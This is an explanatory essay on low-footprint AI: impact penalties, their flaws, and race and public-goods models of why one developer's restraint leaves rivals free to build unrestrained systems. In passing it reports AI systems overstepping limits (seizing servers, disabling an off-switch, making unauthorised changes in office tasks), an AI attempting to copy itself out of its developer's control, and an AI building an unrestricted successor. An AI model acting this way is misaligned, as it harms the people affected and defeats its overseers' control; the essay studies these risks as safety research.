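# Why one developer's low-footprint AI leaves rivals free to build unrestrained systems

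## What a low-footprint AI is

A low-footprint AI is designed to pursue its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. AI safety researchers also call such systems "low-impact" or "reduced-impact". The aim is modest by the field's standards, because the developer tries only to limit how much the system disturbs rather than teach it everything people value.

Suppose two developers sell equally able systems for discovering drugs. Developer A's system reads a laboratory's data, proposes compounds and has almost no other effect on the world. It rents no extra computers, makes no copies of itself and does not interfere in anyone else's business. Developer B's system has no such limit. If taking over other companies' servers is the quickest way to find a better compound, nothing in the system's objective counts against doing so. A has made its own system safer, but B's is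 as dangerous as before, and that danger extends to everyone, including A's staff and customers.

How much A has achieved depends, to begin with, on what "almost no other trace" means.

### The objective and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out the general form that most later proposals share. Their worry is about ordinary goals given to a very powerful machine. Shutting down the internet, for example, is a perfectly good way to filter spam. A designer can add prohibitions (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the machine's power. Armstrong and Levinstein penalise change itself instead. Their AI maximises

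U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, which measures how well the AI does its job. R is the impact penalty, which measures how much the AI changes the world. The weight μ sets how much task score is needed to offset one unit of change.

The task score has a ceiling that the AI can easily get close to. Suppose, for illustration, that u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 1. A modest plan earns u = 0.95 with R = 0.1, so U = 0.85. Seizing every factory on Earth earns u = 1 with R = 50, so U = −49, and the AI prefers the modest plan. If u instead counted paperclips, with no ceiling, seizing the factories would yield a trillion of them, and a penalty of 50 would barely change the score.

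Armstrong and Levinstein measure the AI's change to the world against a baseline in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. To make the comparison precise, they imagine that the "on" signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not. The AI compares its forecast of the world given X with its forecast given ¬X, and a small R means that the two forecasts nearly agree. The comparison works even though ¬X is very unlikely, because a forecast conditional on an event does not depend on how probable the event is.

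They would also put the AI in a sealed box to keep people outside from seeing whether it is running, since the news that a powerful AI exists would itself change the world. The box is not meant to contain the AI.

Simpler baselines do worse. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider measuring change against the world as it was when the AI started. Other people keep changing the world after that, so the AI would have a reason to stop them and reverse every change.

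But the never-switched-on baseline has its own flaw, called offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would break if the robot were never switched on, so the robot can rescue it, collect the reward, and then put it back on the belt to shrink the penalty. Some offsetting is desirable, such as closing the front door after leaving for the shops. Lindner and colleagues found no existing baseline that allows desirable offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

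### Ways to measure impact

Every action rearranges atoms, and the resulting differences grow over time. A useful R has to exclude nearly all of these differences and still detect a machine that is taking over the world. Armstrong and Levinstein propose three main ways to do this.

One is to describe the world by an enormous list of coarse variables, millions or billions of them, as varied as possible. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V(w) for the list of values that these variables take in a possible world w. Then

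R = max over w of | P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X) |

This R is the largest change that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any set of readings. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the readings. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI uses its own best estimates. The designer must leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use. Because R is a difference between two probabilities, it can never exceed 1. Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty without an upper limit, so this measure needs a large μ to compensate.

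A different measure looks at how much it matters to know that the AI was on. Take a large collection of goals u′ that people might hold, and a large stock of other facts about the world, from which one can draw any set S. Then

R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |

where E is the expected score on the goal. If the AI's impact is low, a person who already knows the facts in S learns almost nothing important from hearing that somebody switched it on, whatever that person happens to care about.

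The last measure is undetectability: how much of the future one must inspect to tell that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein compare it to asking whether some particular person lived in nineteenth-century London. If no record or trace could settle the question today, that person's impact was very low. To formalise this, take a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a random fraction ρ of all the data in it. Call that sample g(ρ), and let b be the background knowledge from before the AI started. Then

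R = the smallest ρ at which E′( P(g(ρ) | X, b) / P(g(ρ) | ¬X, b) ) > 10

or at which the same holds with the ratio upside down. E′ is the AI's own estimate, and the 10 is an arbitrary threshold for "the evidence now clearly favours one answer". An AI that had reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere, and a tiny sample would expose it. Note that this number goes up as the AI gets harder to detect, so it cannot serve as a penalty as it stands. A designer would have to turn it round, for instance by penalising 1 − ρ. An AI that succeeds on this measure also leaves very little for an outside inspector to find.

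Later work moved from the state of the world to the options that remain open in it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could do at goals other than its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best long-run score the AI could still get on some other goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

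Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the AI's reward is its task reward minus a weight λ times this penalty, suitably scaled. Breaking a vase lowers the score on every goal that involves vases. Gains count as well as losses, because an AI that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost anything. The comparison with doing nothing starts afresh at every step, which removes the reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The tests took place in gridworlds, toy environments of a few squares, where as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. One version of the method, which did not plan ahead, still failed the off-switch test. A year later Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, avoided many side effects in richer simulations with a single random goal.

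### Technical doubts

These results are encouraging, but they come from small worlds. In the real world, the first difficulty is that a measure of impact can count physical changes that don't matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be a tiny change in comparison. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It picks a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no change to the penalty's weight fixes this problem.

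So R has to reflect what people care about, which brings back the human values the approach was supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel still expect this to be easier than teaching an AI human values in full. They point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big event, whatever they thought of its merits. That seems right for invasions, but it is less clear for the slower, more diffuse changes that a commercial AI might cause.

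Butterfly effects are harder to dismiss. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the other candidate, who wins. They do not want to count this as high impact, so they propose counting only the effects the AI could predict in advance. But under that rule, an AI that predicts better has more effects counted against it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the pressure to do nothing grows with the AI's ability to foresee the detailed consequences of its actions. Weakening its foresight would not solve the problem, because an AI needs foresight to avoid side effects.

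This makes the AI less useful. The obvious way to choose μ is to start high, where the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower μ a million times while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. There may be no safe range at all, because news that an AI did something noticeable can itself change economic policy or the course of AI research. Gradual lowering did seem to work in the gridworld tests, but a gridworld has no people to report on or react to what the AI does.

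Armstrong and Levinstein address this by exempting the result that people want from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and in the baseline world a random pick replaces its recommendation. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which somebody made money on a lucky one-in-a-thousand guess. It can be useful and still have a low impact by this standard. But the penalty no longer covers whatever the AI does through the exempted channel. Armstrong and Levinstein apply similar methods to larger jobs, including one in which a pair of AIs jointly deflect an asteroid.

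Naiff and Goel note that a penalty on the AI's own gains in ability can miss a second, unrestricted AI that the first one builds.

Current commercial systems are far from low-footprint, even in easy settings. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 simulated office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks with no ambiguity. Authorisation is narrower than R, since a user can authorise an action that transforms the world, and some unauthorised changes are trivial. The underlying concern is the same, however, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces it to the earlier research on side effects.

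### Why one good design does not settle the matter

Even if A solves all of this and everyone knows how A built a useful system with a tiny footprint, B can still decline to copy it.

Alexander Turner, who led the attainable utility work, made this point against his own research programme. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he notes that such a safeguard requires extra computation and time to implement, and slows training if the developer starts cautiously. Competition pushes people to avoid these burdens. If the world knows how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, he writes, the first person to discard the impact measure "ends the game". He also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who says low impact would be the right thing to want in a world that could build a transformative AI, has collectively decided not to, and mainly fears doing it by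 accident. Christiano thinks such a world is unlikely. If he is right about where low impact belongs, the technique presupposes a joint decision that A cannot make alone.

Economists and political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that not cooperating is in its own interest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this definition and applies it to companies tempted to skimp on safety. The definition is deliberately looser than an older one, which required that not cooperating be better for each party whatever the others do. The newer one requires only that it be better given what each party expects the others to do.

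The difference distinguishes two games. The table gives illustrative payoffs to developer A, where higher is better. "Holding back" means building only low-footprint systems. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | B holds back | B builds without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A builds without the limit** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

A prisoner's dilemma differs in only one cell of the payoff table. A does better by dropping the limit, whether B keeps it (4 against 3) or drops it (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both developers drop the limit and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

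In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 3 against 2) and to drop the limit if the other does (1 against 0). Both holding back and both dropping the limit are therefore stable outcomes. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from dropping the limit, so A should hold back when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by dropping the limit whatever the value of p.

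Most of the formal work concerns states racing to build superintelligence, which is not quite the same question as which game A and B are in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that such a race is a trust dilemma, because it carries risks of war, loss of control of the machine and domestic tyranny that no participant would choose if the others stayed out. The paper's own example shows how heavily this result depends on the estimated risks. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and rates both outcomes as equally disastrous, it builds. If the second figure is 5% instead, the same reasoning favours restraint.

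*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game from a single model. The main variable is how much harm each state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, relative to the benefit of winning safely. When states rate that harm low enough, a race is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this range. When they rate it higher, the situation can become an assurance game. Racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, as the two developers here are assumed to be.

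Adding an impact penalty is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, so the payoffs for companies could be more favorable than these. They depend heavily on how safe B thinks its own system is. If B thinks an unrestrained system could ruin B along with everyone else, the payoff in the disputed cell of the table is low and the game is one of assurance. If B is confident that its system will behave safely, the payoff is high and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even if B is wrong. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse. For instance, convincing B that A has really held back could be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma B would still build without the limit.

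## How one developer's restraint changes the total risk

Developer A can restrain its own AI without waiting for B, whichever game the two are in. How much safer that makes everyone depends on how many other developers there are and how dangerous their systems are.

### The chance that at least one system fails

Suppose N developers each run a powerful AI, and developer i's system has a probability pᵢ of causing a global catastrophe over the next ten years. The chance that it causes none is 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every system stays safe is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore

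P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses this product as the base case in its model of developers racing each other.

If five developers each carry a 10% risk, P = 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If A makes its own system perfectly safe, four risky systems remain and P = 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If four developers hold back and one does not, P is still 10%.

A has removed a 10% risk, yet the total has fallen by less than 7 percentage points. This is because A's restraint matters only if A's system would have caused a catastrophe and nobody else's would. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%. The more dangerous the other systems are, the smaller it gets:

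| Risk from each unrestrained system | Total risk, none of five restrained | One restrained | Four restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 59% | 20% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

A's restraint lowers the total risk most when each system's risk is 20%, and even then by only 8 percentage points. At 90%, it barely lowers the total. So people who think unrestrained AI is very likely to be disastrous can expect the least benefit from one careful developer.

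The rivals' risk may also change when A holds back, for instance because they take over A's customers and have more money to build with. If each of the four rivals' risk rises from 10% to 12.3%, the level q at which (1 − q)⁴ = 0.9⁵, this cancels the whole benefit of A's restraint. With N developers, a relative rise of about 1/(N − 1) in each rival's risk is enough. A single rival's risk would have to rise to 19%, but with nineteen rivals, a rise to 10.5% each would be enough. The economist Scott Barrett describes the same problem with pollution in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Countries that cut emissions raise their own industry's costs, so some of the polluting production moves to countries that have not, which economists call leakage.

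### What happens if risky projects continue

The calculation so far covers one set of systems over one period. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers what happens when developers keep starting new projects. A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from ordinary AI to AI far beyond human ability. Dewey argues that if each project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. Dewey's earlier talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), similarly argued that accidental misuse becomes likely over many uses even if each use is fairly safe.

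If every project carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving k projects is 0.9ᵏ. That is 35% after ten projects, 12% after twenty and 0.5% after fifty. If each of the five developers starts one project a year, the chance of survival halves about every 16 months. If A stops, it halves about every 20 months, which gives everyone a quarter more time. The chance of survival still goes to zero if the period of risk never ends, but the extra time could be very valuable if somebody uses it to end that period.

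But this result depends on the risk per project staying roughly constant, or at least not falling too quickly, and there are reasons to think it could fall. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models risk as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives given that it has not happened yet. The hazard adds up over time to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any given level of capability to about 36% of what it was.

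With that factor applied, the five developers' hazard is 0.53 in the first year, 0.19 in the second, and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.82. Humanity then has a 44% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A holds back from the start, the chance rises to 52%, so A's restraint permanently lowers the risk as well as giving humanity more time.

This may be too hopeful, because AI systems keep getting more capable. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a system of a given ability, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in ability. In the calibration, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month sprint to superhuman AI falls in the last three months. Safety research would have to outpace that increase for the total risk to level off.

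### Local and global solutions

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safety solution local if it affects only one AI and global if it affects any potential AI. An impact penalty is local, as are most ways of aligning an AI or confining it. They argue that a local solution that cannot be applied globally cannot by itself determine the course of history, because many other AIs may appear without it. A local solution can become global if something, such as an international agreement, extends it to other AIs.

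This seems right as long as "determine" keeps its full meaning. Cutting the risk from 41% to 34% is a very large benefit when everybody's life is at stake, and few other things a single company could do would compare. But a 34% risk remains, and A cannot reduce it further by making its own system even safer.

Turner gives a harsher warning that the first person to discard the penalty ends the game. This applies for as long as low-footprint systems somehow have to get everyone to a stable future. Turner says the same of the first person to set the AI's "aggressiveness" too high, which means allowing it too much impact. A careful developer could do this by accident while lowering μ.

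Turner assumes that pᵢ is close to 1 for any developer who loosens the penalty too far. Survival then requires every developer to keep the penalty and set it correctly. If each of five developers is 95% likely to do both, the chance that all of them do is 77%. If an unrestrained system would probably be harmless, Turner's conclusion does not follow, and the 10% row of the table is a better guide.

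### Weakest links and best shots

Protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. The usual theory assumes that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount can also be the smallest contribution or the largest.

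Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the difference with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the total work put into it, contributions add up. If each person builds one stretch and the enemy attacks the lowest, the city's safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best shot. Barrett gives real cases of each. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, wherever they take place. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to eliminate it undoes the work of all the others. The polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because Americans developed it for the United States and the whole world could use it.

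*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the weakest-link model to unsafe development, on the grounds that it could endanger everyone wherever it happens, as a disease outbreak can. The formula only partly supports treating restraint this way. The chance that everyone survives can't be higher than the chance that the most dangerous system stays safe. Below that ceiling, the developers' hazards add up, as emissions do. When all five systems carry a 10% risk, A removes a fifth of the total hazard by holding back. When one rival's system carries a 90% risk and the other four carry 10% each, A's restraint lowers the total risk only from 93.4% to 92.7%. Restraint is therefore closest to a weakest-link good when one developer is much more reckless than the rest, or when any unrestrained system would almost certainly be catastrophic.

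A defence that could find and stop a rogue AI wherever it started would be a best-shot good, like the asteroid-deflecting missile system in Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (discussed in Anomaly's 2009 review). Once one country has such a system, everyone is safe from the asteroid. Stopping people from launching a rogue AI, however, again depends on the weakest link. Barrett treats preventing a bioterrorist attack the same way, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all of them. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot count on the others, so Barrett expects countries to spend too little on prevention and to stockpile vaccines instead. AI developers and governments are similarly tempted to spend on protecting themselves from other people's systems and too little on restraining their own.

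The difference in incentives at first looks good for restraint. Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary one, and fall further short with a best-shot good. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed that people leave the work to others least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. When the lowest stretch of wall determines everyone's protection, nobody can rely on a neighbour's work to make up for their own neglect. Varian shows that each party will match the other's effort, up to the level it would choose for itself. This is much like the assurance game, in which A holds back if B does.

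But a builder who shirks in these models saves only the cost of building, whereas a developer who drops the impact penalty might also win the market. That extra gain can turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The problem also gets worse as the number of developers grows. Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. Similarly, Gan finds that if each AI lab's system carries its own fixed hazard, total risk in the calibrated cases rises with the number of labs, even though each lab may do less research.

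### When the formula misleads

Independence is a strong assumption for companies that use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flaw in their common methods makes each of the five systems 20% likely to cause a catastrophe, and that otherwise all five are harmless. Each system still carries a 10% risk, but the total is 34% instead of 41%, and A's restraint lowers it by 4 percentage points instead of 7. In the extreme case, where all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total is 10% and A achieves nothing by holding back alone. So correlation makes the total risk lower than the formula predicts, but it also makes one developer's restraint less useful.

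Near misses can also undermine the assumption that systems fail independently. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects a simple "at least one fails" model for the many AI systems that a single developer runs. If one system makes a competent attempt to copy itself out of the developer's control and fails, the developer would probably watch all similar systems more closely, or even shut them down. Other companies could do the same, provided the company that had the near miss tells them. A near miss at B might then make everyone safer without any restraint by A.

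The formula also leaves out catastrophes that no single developer causes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a group that releases a powerful AI for managing machine-learning projects. The AI lacks some key ability and is not dangerous by itself, but it becomes unstoppable when combined with another group's work. Neither group is solely responsible. Many systems could also slowly push the world in a bad direction while nobody has much idea of what is going on. Turner doubts that limiting any one AI's impact would do much about that.

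Jensen and colleagues consider an alternative case in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, because only the most capable system is powerful enough. Total risk is then the average of the developers' risks, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. If five developers are equally likely to win and each poses a 10% risk, the total is 10%. A's restraint cuts it to 8% if A remains as likely to win as before. But if the penalty makes A's system less competitive and halves its chance of winning, the total is 9%. If A can no longer win at all, its restraint doesn't reduce the total, which stays at 10%.

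Some developers are more dangerous than others, so the effect of restraint depends on who adopts it. If A's system carries a 30% risk and each of the four others carries 5%, the total is 43%, and A's restraint alone lowers it to 19%. This would give the most dangerous developer an excellent reason to hold back. But the companies most willing to adopt an impact penalty are probably those that were already careful. If A's system carries a 2% risk and each of the others carries 12%, A's restraint only lowers the total from 41% to 40%.

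### What unilateral restraint still buys

The most important benefit may be the design itself. Every developer has to exercise restraint, but only one has to work out how to build a useful low-footprint system. Similarly, eradicating polio takes every country, but the vaccine had to be invented only once. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread, even if intellectual property rules delay it, and they suggest the best-shot model for fundamental technical advances. If A publishes its design and each of the four rivals independently has an even chance of adopting it, the total risk falls to 19%, compared with 34% if nobody copies A.

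Rivals are much more likely to copy an impact penalty that customers hardly notice than one that makes their products much less useful. Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it, a penalty makes B's product less useful and mostly benefits everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety research often improves capabilities, so a published design could help B build a stronger system without the limit.

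One developer's restraint is a poor substitute for a rule that binds everyone. Gan models restraint as slower research rather than a smaller footprint, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race. In the model, a common rule that sets one pace for all three lowers that chance to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by less.

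Still, A's restraint increases the effect of the next developer's restraint on the total risk. In the example with five developers each at 10%, the first to hold back lowers the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, the second by 7.3 and the last by 10.

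## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

Most of the calculations so far kept the rivals' behaviour fixed. In practice B will react to what A does, and B's reaction depends partly on how the limit affects A's business.

### What the limit costs and what it might earn

A low-footprint limit costs its developer money. A's drug-discovery system turns down jobs that involve large changes to the world, such as reorganising a customer's factories, and B's system accepts them. A's engineers also have to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it cautiously, so each release comes later. Some customers leave for B, which leaves A with less revenue for research. A limit on A's products can therefore slow its research too, perhaps a year or two later.

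A might also gain some customers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. They expect companies to compete on results that customers can trust and on willingness to insure those results. A system that touches few things should leave less to check. But Catalini and colleagues also expect that deploying unchecked systems will often be profitable, because the company keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

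How much A saves in liability depends on how much of the damage a court could make a developer pay for. Suppose B's system has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. If B would have to pay for all of it, its expected liability is $200 million a year, and B would give up $100 million of profit to avoid it. If B has only $1 billion to lose, its expected liability is $20 million, so B carries on. If the accident would kill everyone, B's expected liability is zero.

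Liability could make a low footprint profitable where the danger is an ordinary accident, but it does much less to address the worst cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

People in the industry are gloomier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The paper adds that a company pausing alone might lose years of progress and fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. The loss to the company is easy to believe, but the claim that no one would be safer is too strong in most of the models below, although one comes close to supporting it.

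### Slower research as a stand-in for a smaller footprint

In these models, restraint means slower research on more capable AI, or extra precautions that slow a developer down. None of them includes an impact penalty, so their results apply only partly to low-footprint AI.

The analogy works best for competition. B cares how likely A is to win the market, and it matters little to B whether A falls behind because its research is slow or because its product refuses too many jobs.

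A low-footprint limit reduces what a company can sell but at first leaves its research alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the research group AI Futures Project, proposes nearly the reverse. The US government would make AI companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers, so they would keep earning revenue while their research slowed.

If A restrains itself by slowing its research, people have more time to learn how to make the next system safe, and rivals have less to copy. If A instead uses an impact penalty, its own system becomes less dangerous immediately, but A keeps making discoveries that rivals can use.

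### The original race model

Formal work on this question goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

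If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, every team chooses a safety level of m/n, or full safety if m is at least n. With m = 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. The risk falls when teams mind each other's success less. More surprisingly, it rises when they learn how able everyone is, because a leader with a rival close behind then knows that it has to reduce safety to stay ahead.

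Armstrong and colleagues' model can be applied to a case they do not consider, in which one team commits itself to full safety. With two teams and m = 1, the other team wins with probability 1 − t²/2 if it chooses safety level t. It does best by maximizing t(1 − t²/2), which gives t = 0.82. The rival therefore becomes more careful, because it can do so and still be likely to win, and the total risk falls from 50% to 12%.

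The restrained team wins a third of the time instead of half, but all its wins are now safe, so its chance of a safe win rises from 25% to 33%. This works only if the rival believes the commitment, and once the rival has settled on 0.82, the restrained team could do even better by quietly cutting its own precautions.

### Rivals who follow and rivals who take advantage

In that model each team chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

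The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, which measures how dangerous it is to race forever. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot settle at the safe pace, because the extra growth from racing is worth the danger even when both firms race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is not stable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these two values, perpetual racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable, as in the assurance game.

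Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with λ = 0.9 and with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace, its rival races until it catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Against a rival that keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing from the start (both relative to its initial profit), so it races.

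B races at first in both cases, so A learns very little from watching B catch up. A can learn more from whether B slows down afterwards, but by then A has already lost its lead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in this position. More than 300 participants, working in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more straight away but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

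The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose an unsafe move next. Players also tended to choose unsafe moves more often when behind and less often when ahead, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

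If companies behaved like the players in the experiment, A's restraint would lead B to act more safely, both by setting an example and by letting B get ahead. A would be the most tempted to act unsafely because it is falling behind. But each player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

### A contest between three labs

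Gan's model of labs racing to superhuman AI puts numbers on the rivals' response. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research, and its expected payoff is

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + W)

H is the labs' combined hazard, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. Tₙ is the month in which lab n finishes, and r is the monthly discount rate. W is the value of the lab's business if everyone survives, Π is an extra prize for whichever lab ends up leading the market, and pₙ is lab n's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

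Suppose that three labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. The month saves r = 0.25% in discounting. It also improves the lab's odds of winning the prize, and that improvement is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to win. With N = 3 and π = 0.5, that comes to 2.5%, so the lab gains 2.75% of its expected payoff.

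Against this, the lab weighs the hazard that its own hurry adds. Let V be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if all the labs took one more month. A single lab controls only a third of that, so it compares 2.75% with V/3. Multiplying by N gives the condition for accepting a month's delay:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

Under a common rule, every lab slows down together, so none loses ground to the others, and each lab's sacrifice reduces the hazard from all three. The delay is therefore worth accepting once V reaches r, which is 0.25%. Under a voluntary agreement that covers safety checks but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, the threshold is still 8.3%.

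With all three labs racing, each spends 50% of its computing power on research, they finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and works out what the other two would do:

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk if only that lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
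|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The top row is the share that the common rule would choose. A lab that adopts it nearly stops its research, and the world is safer by 18 percentage points. Most of that comes from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their slowing down contributes only the last 4 points. (The 6% for the common rule assumes that labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. At 25%, it would be the 4.1% given earlier.)

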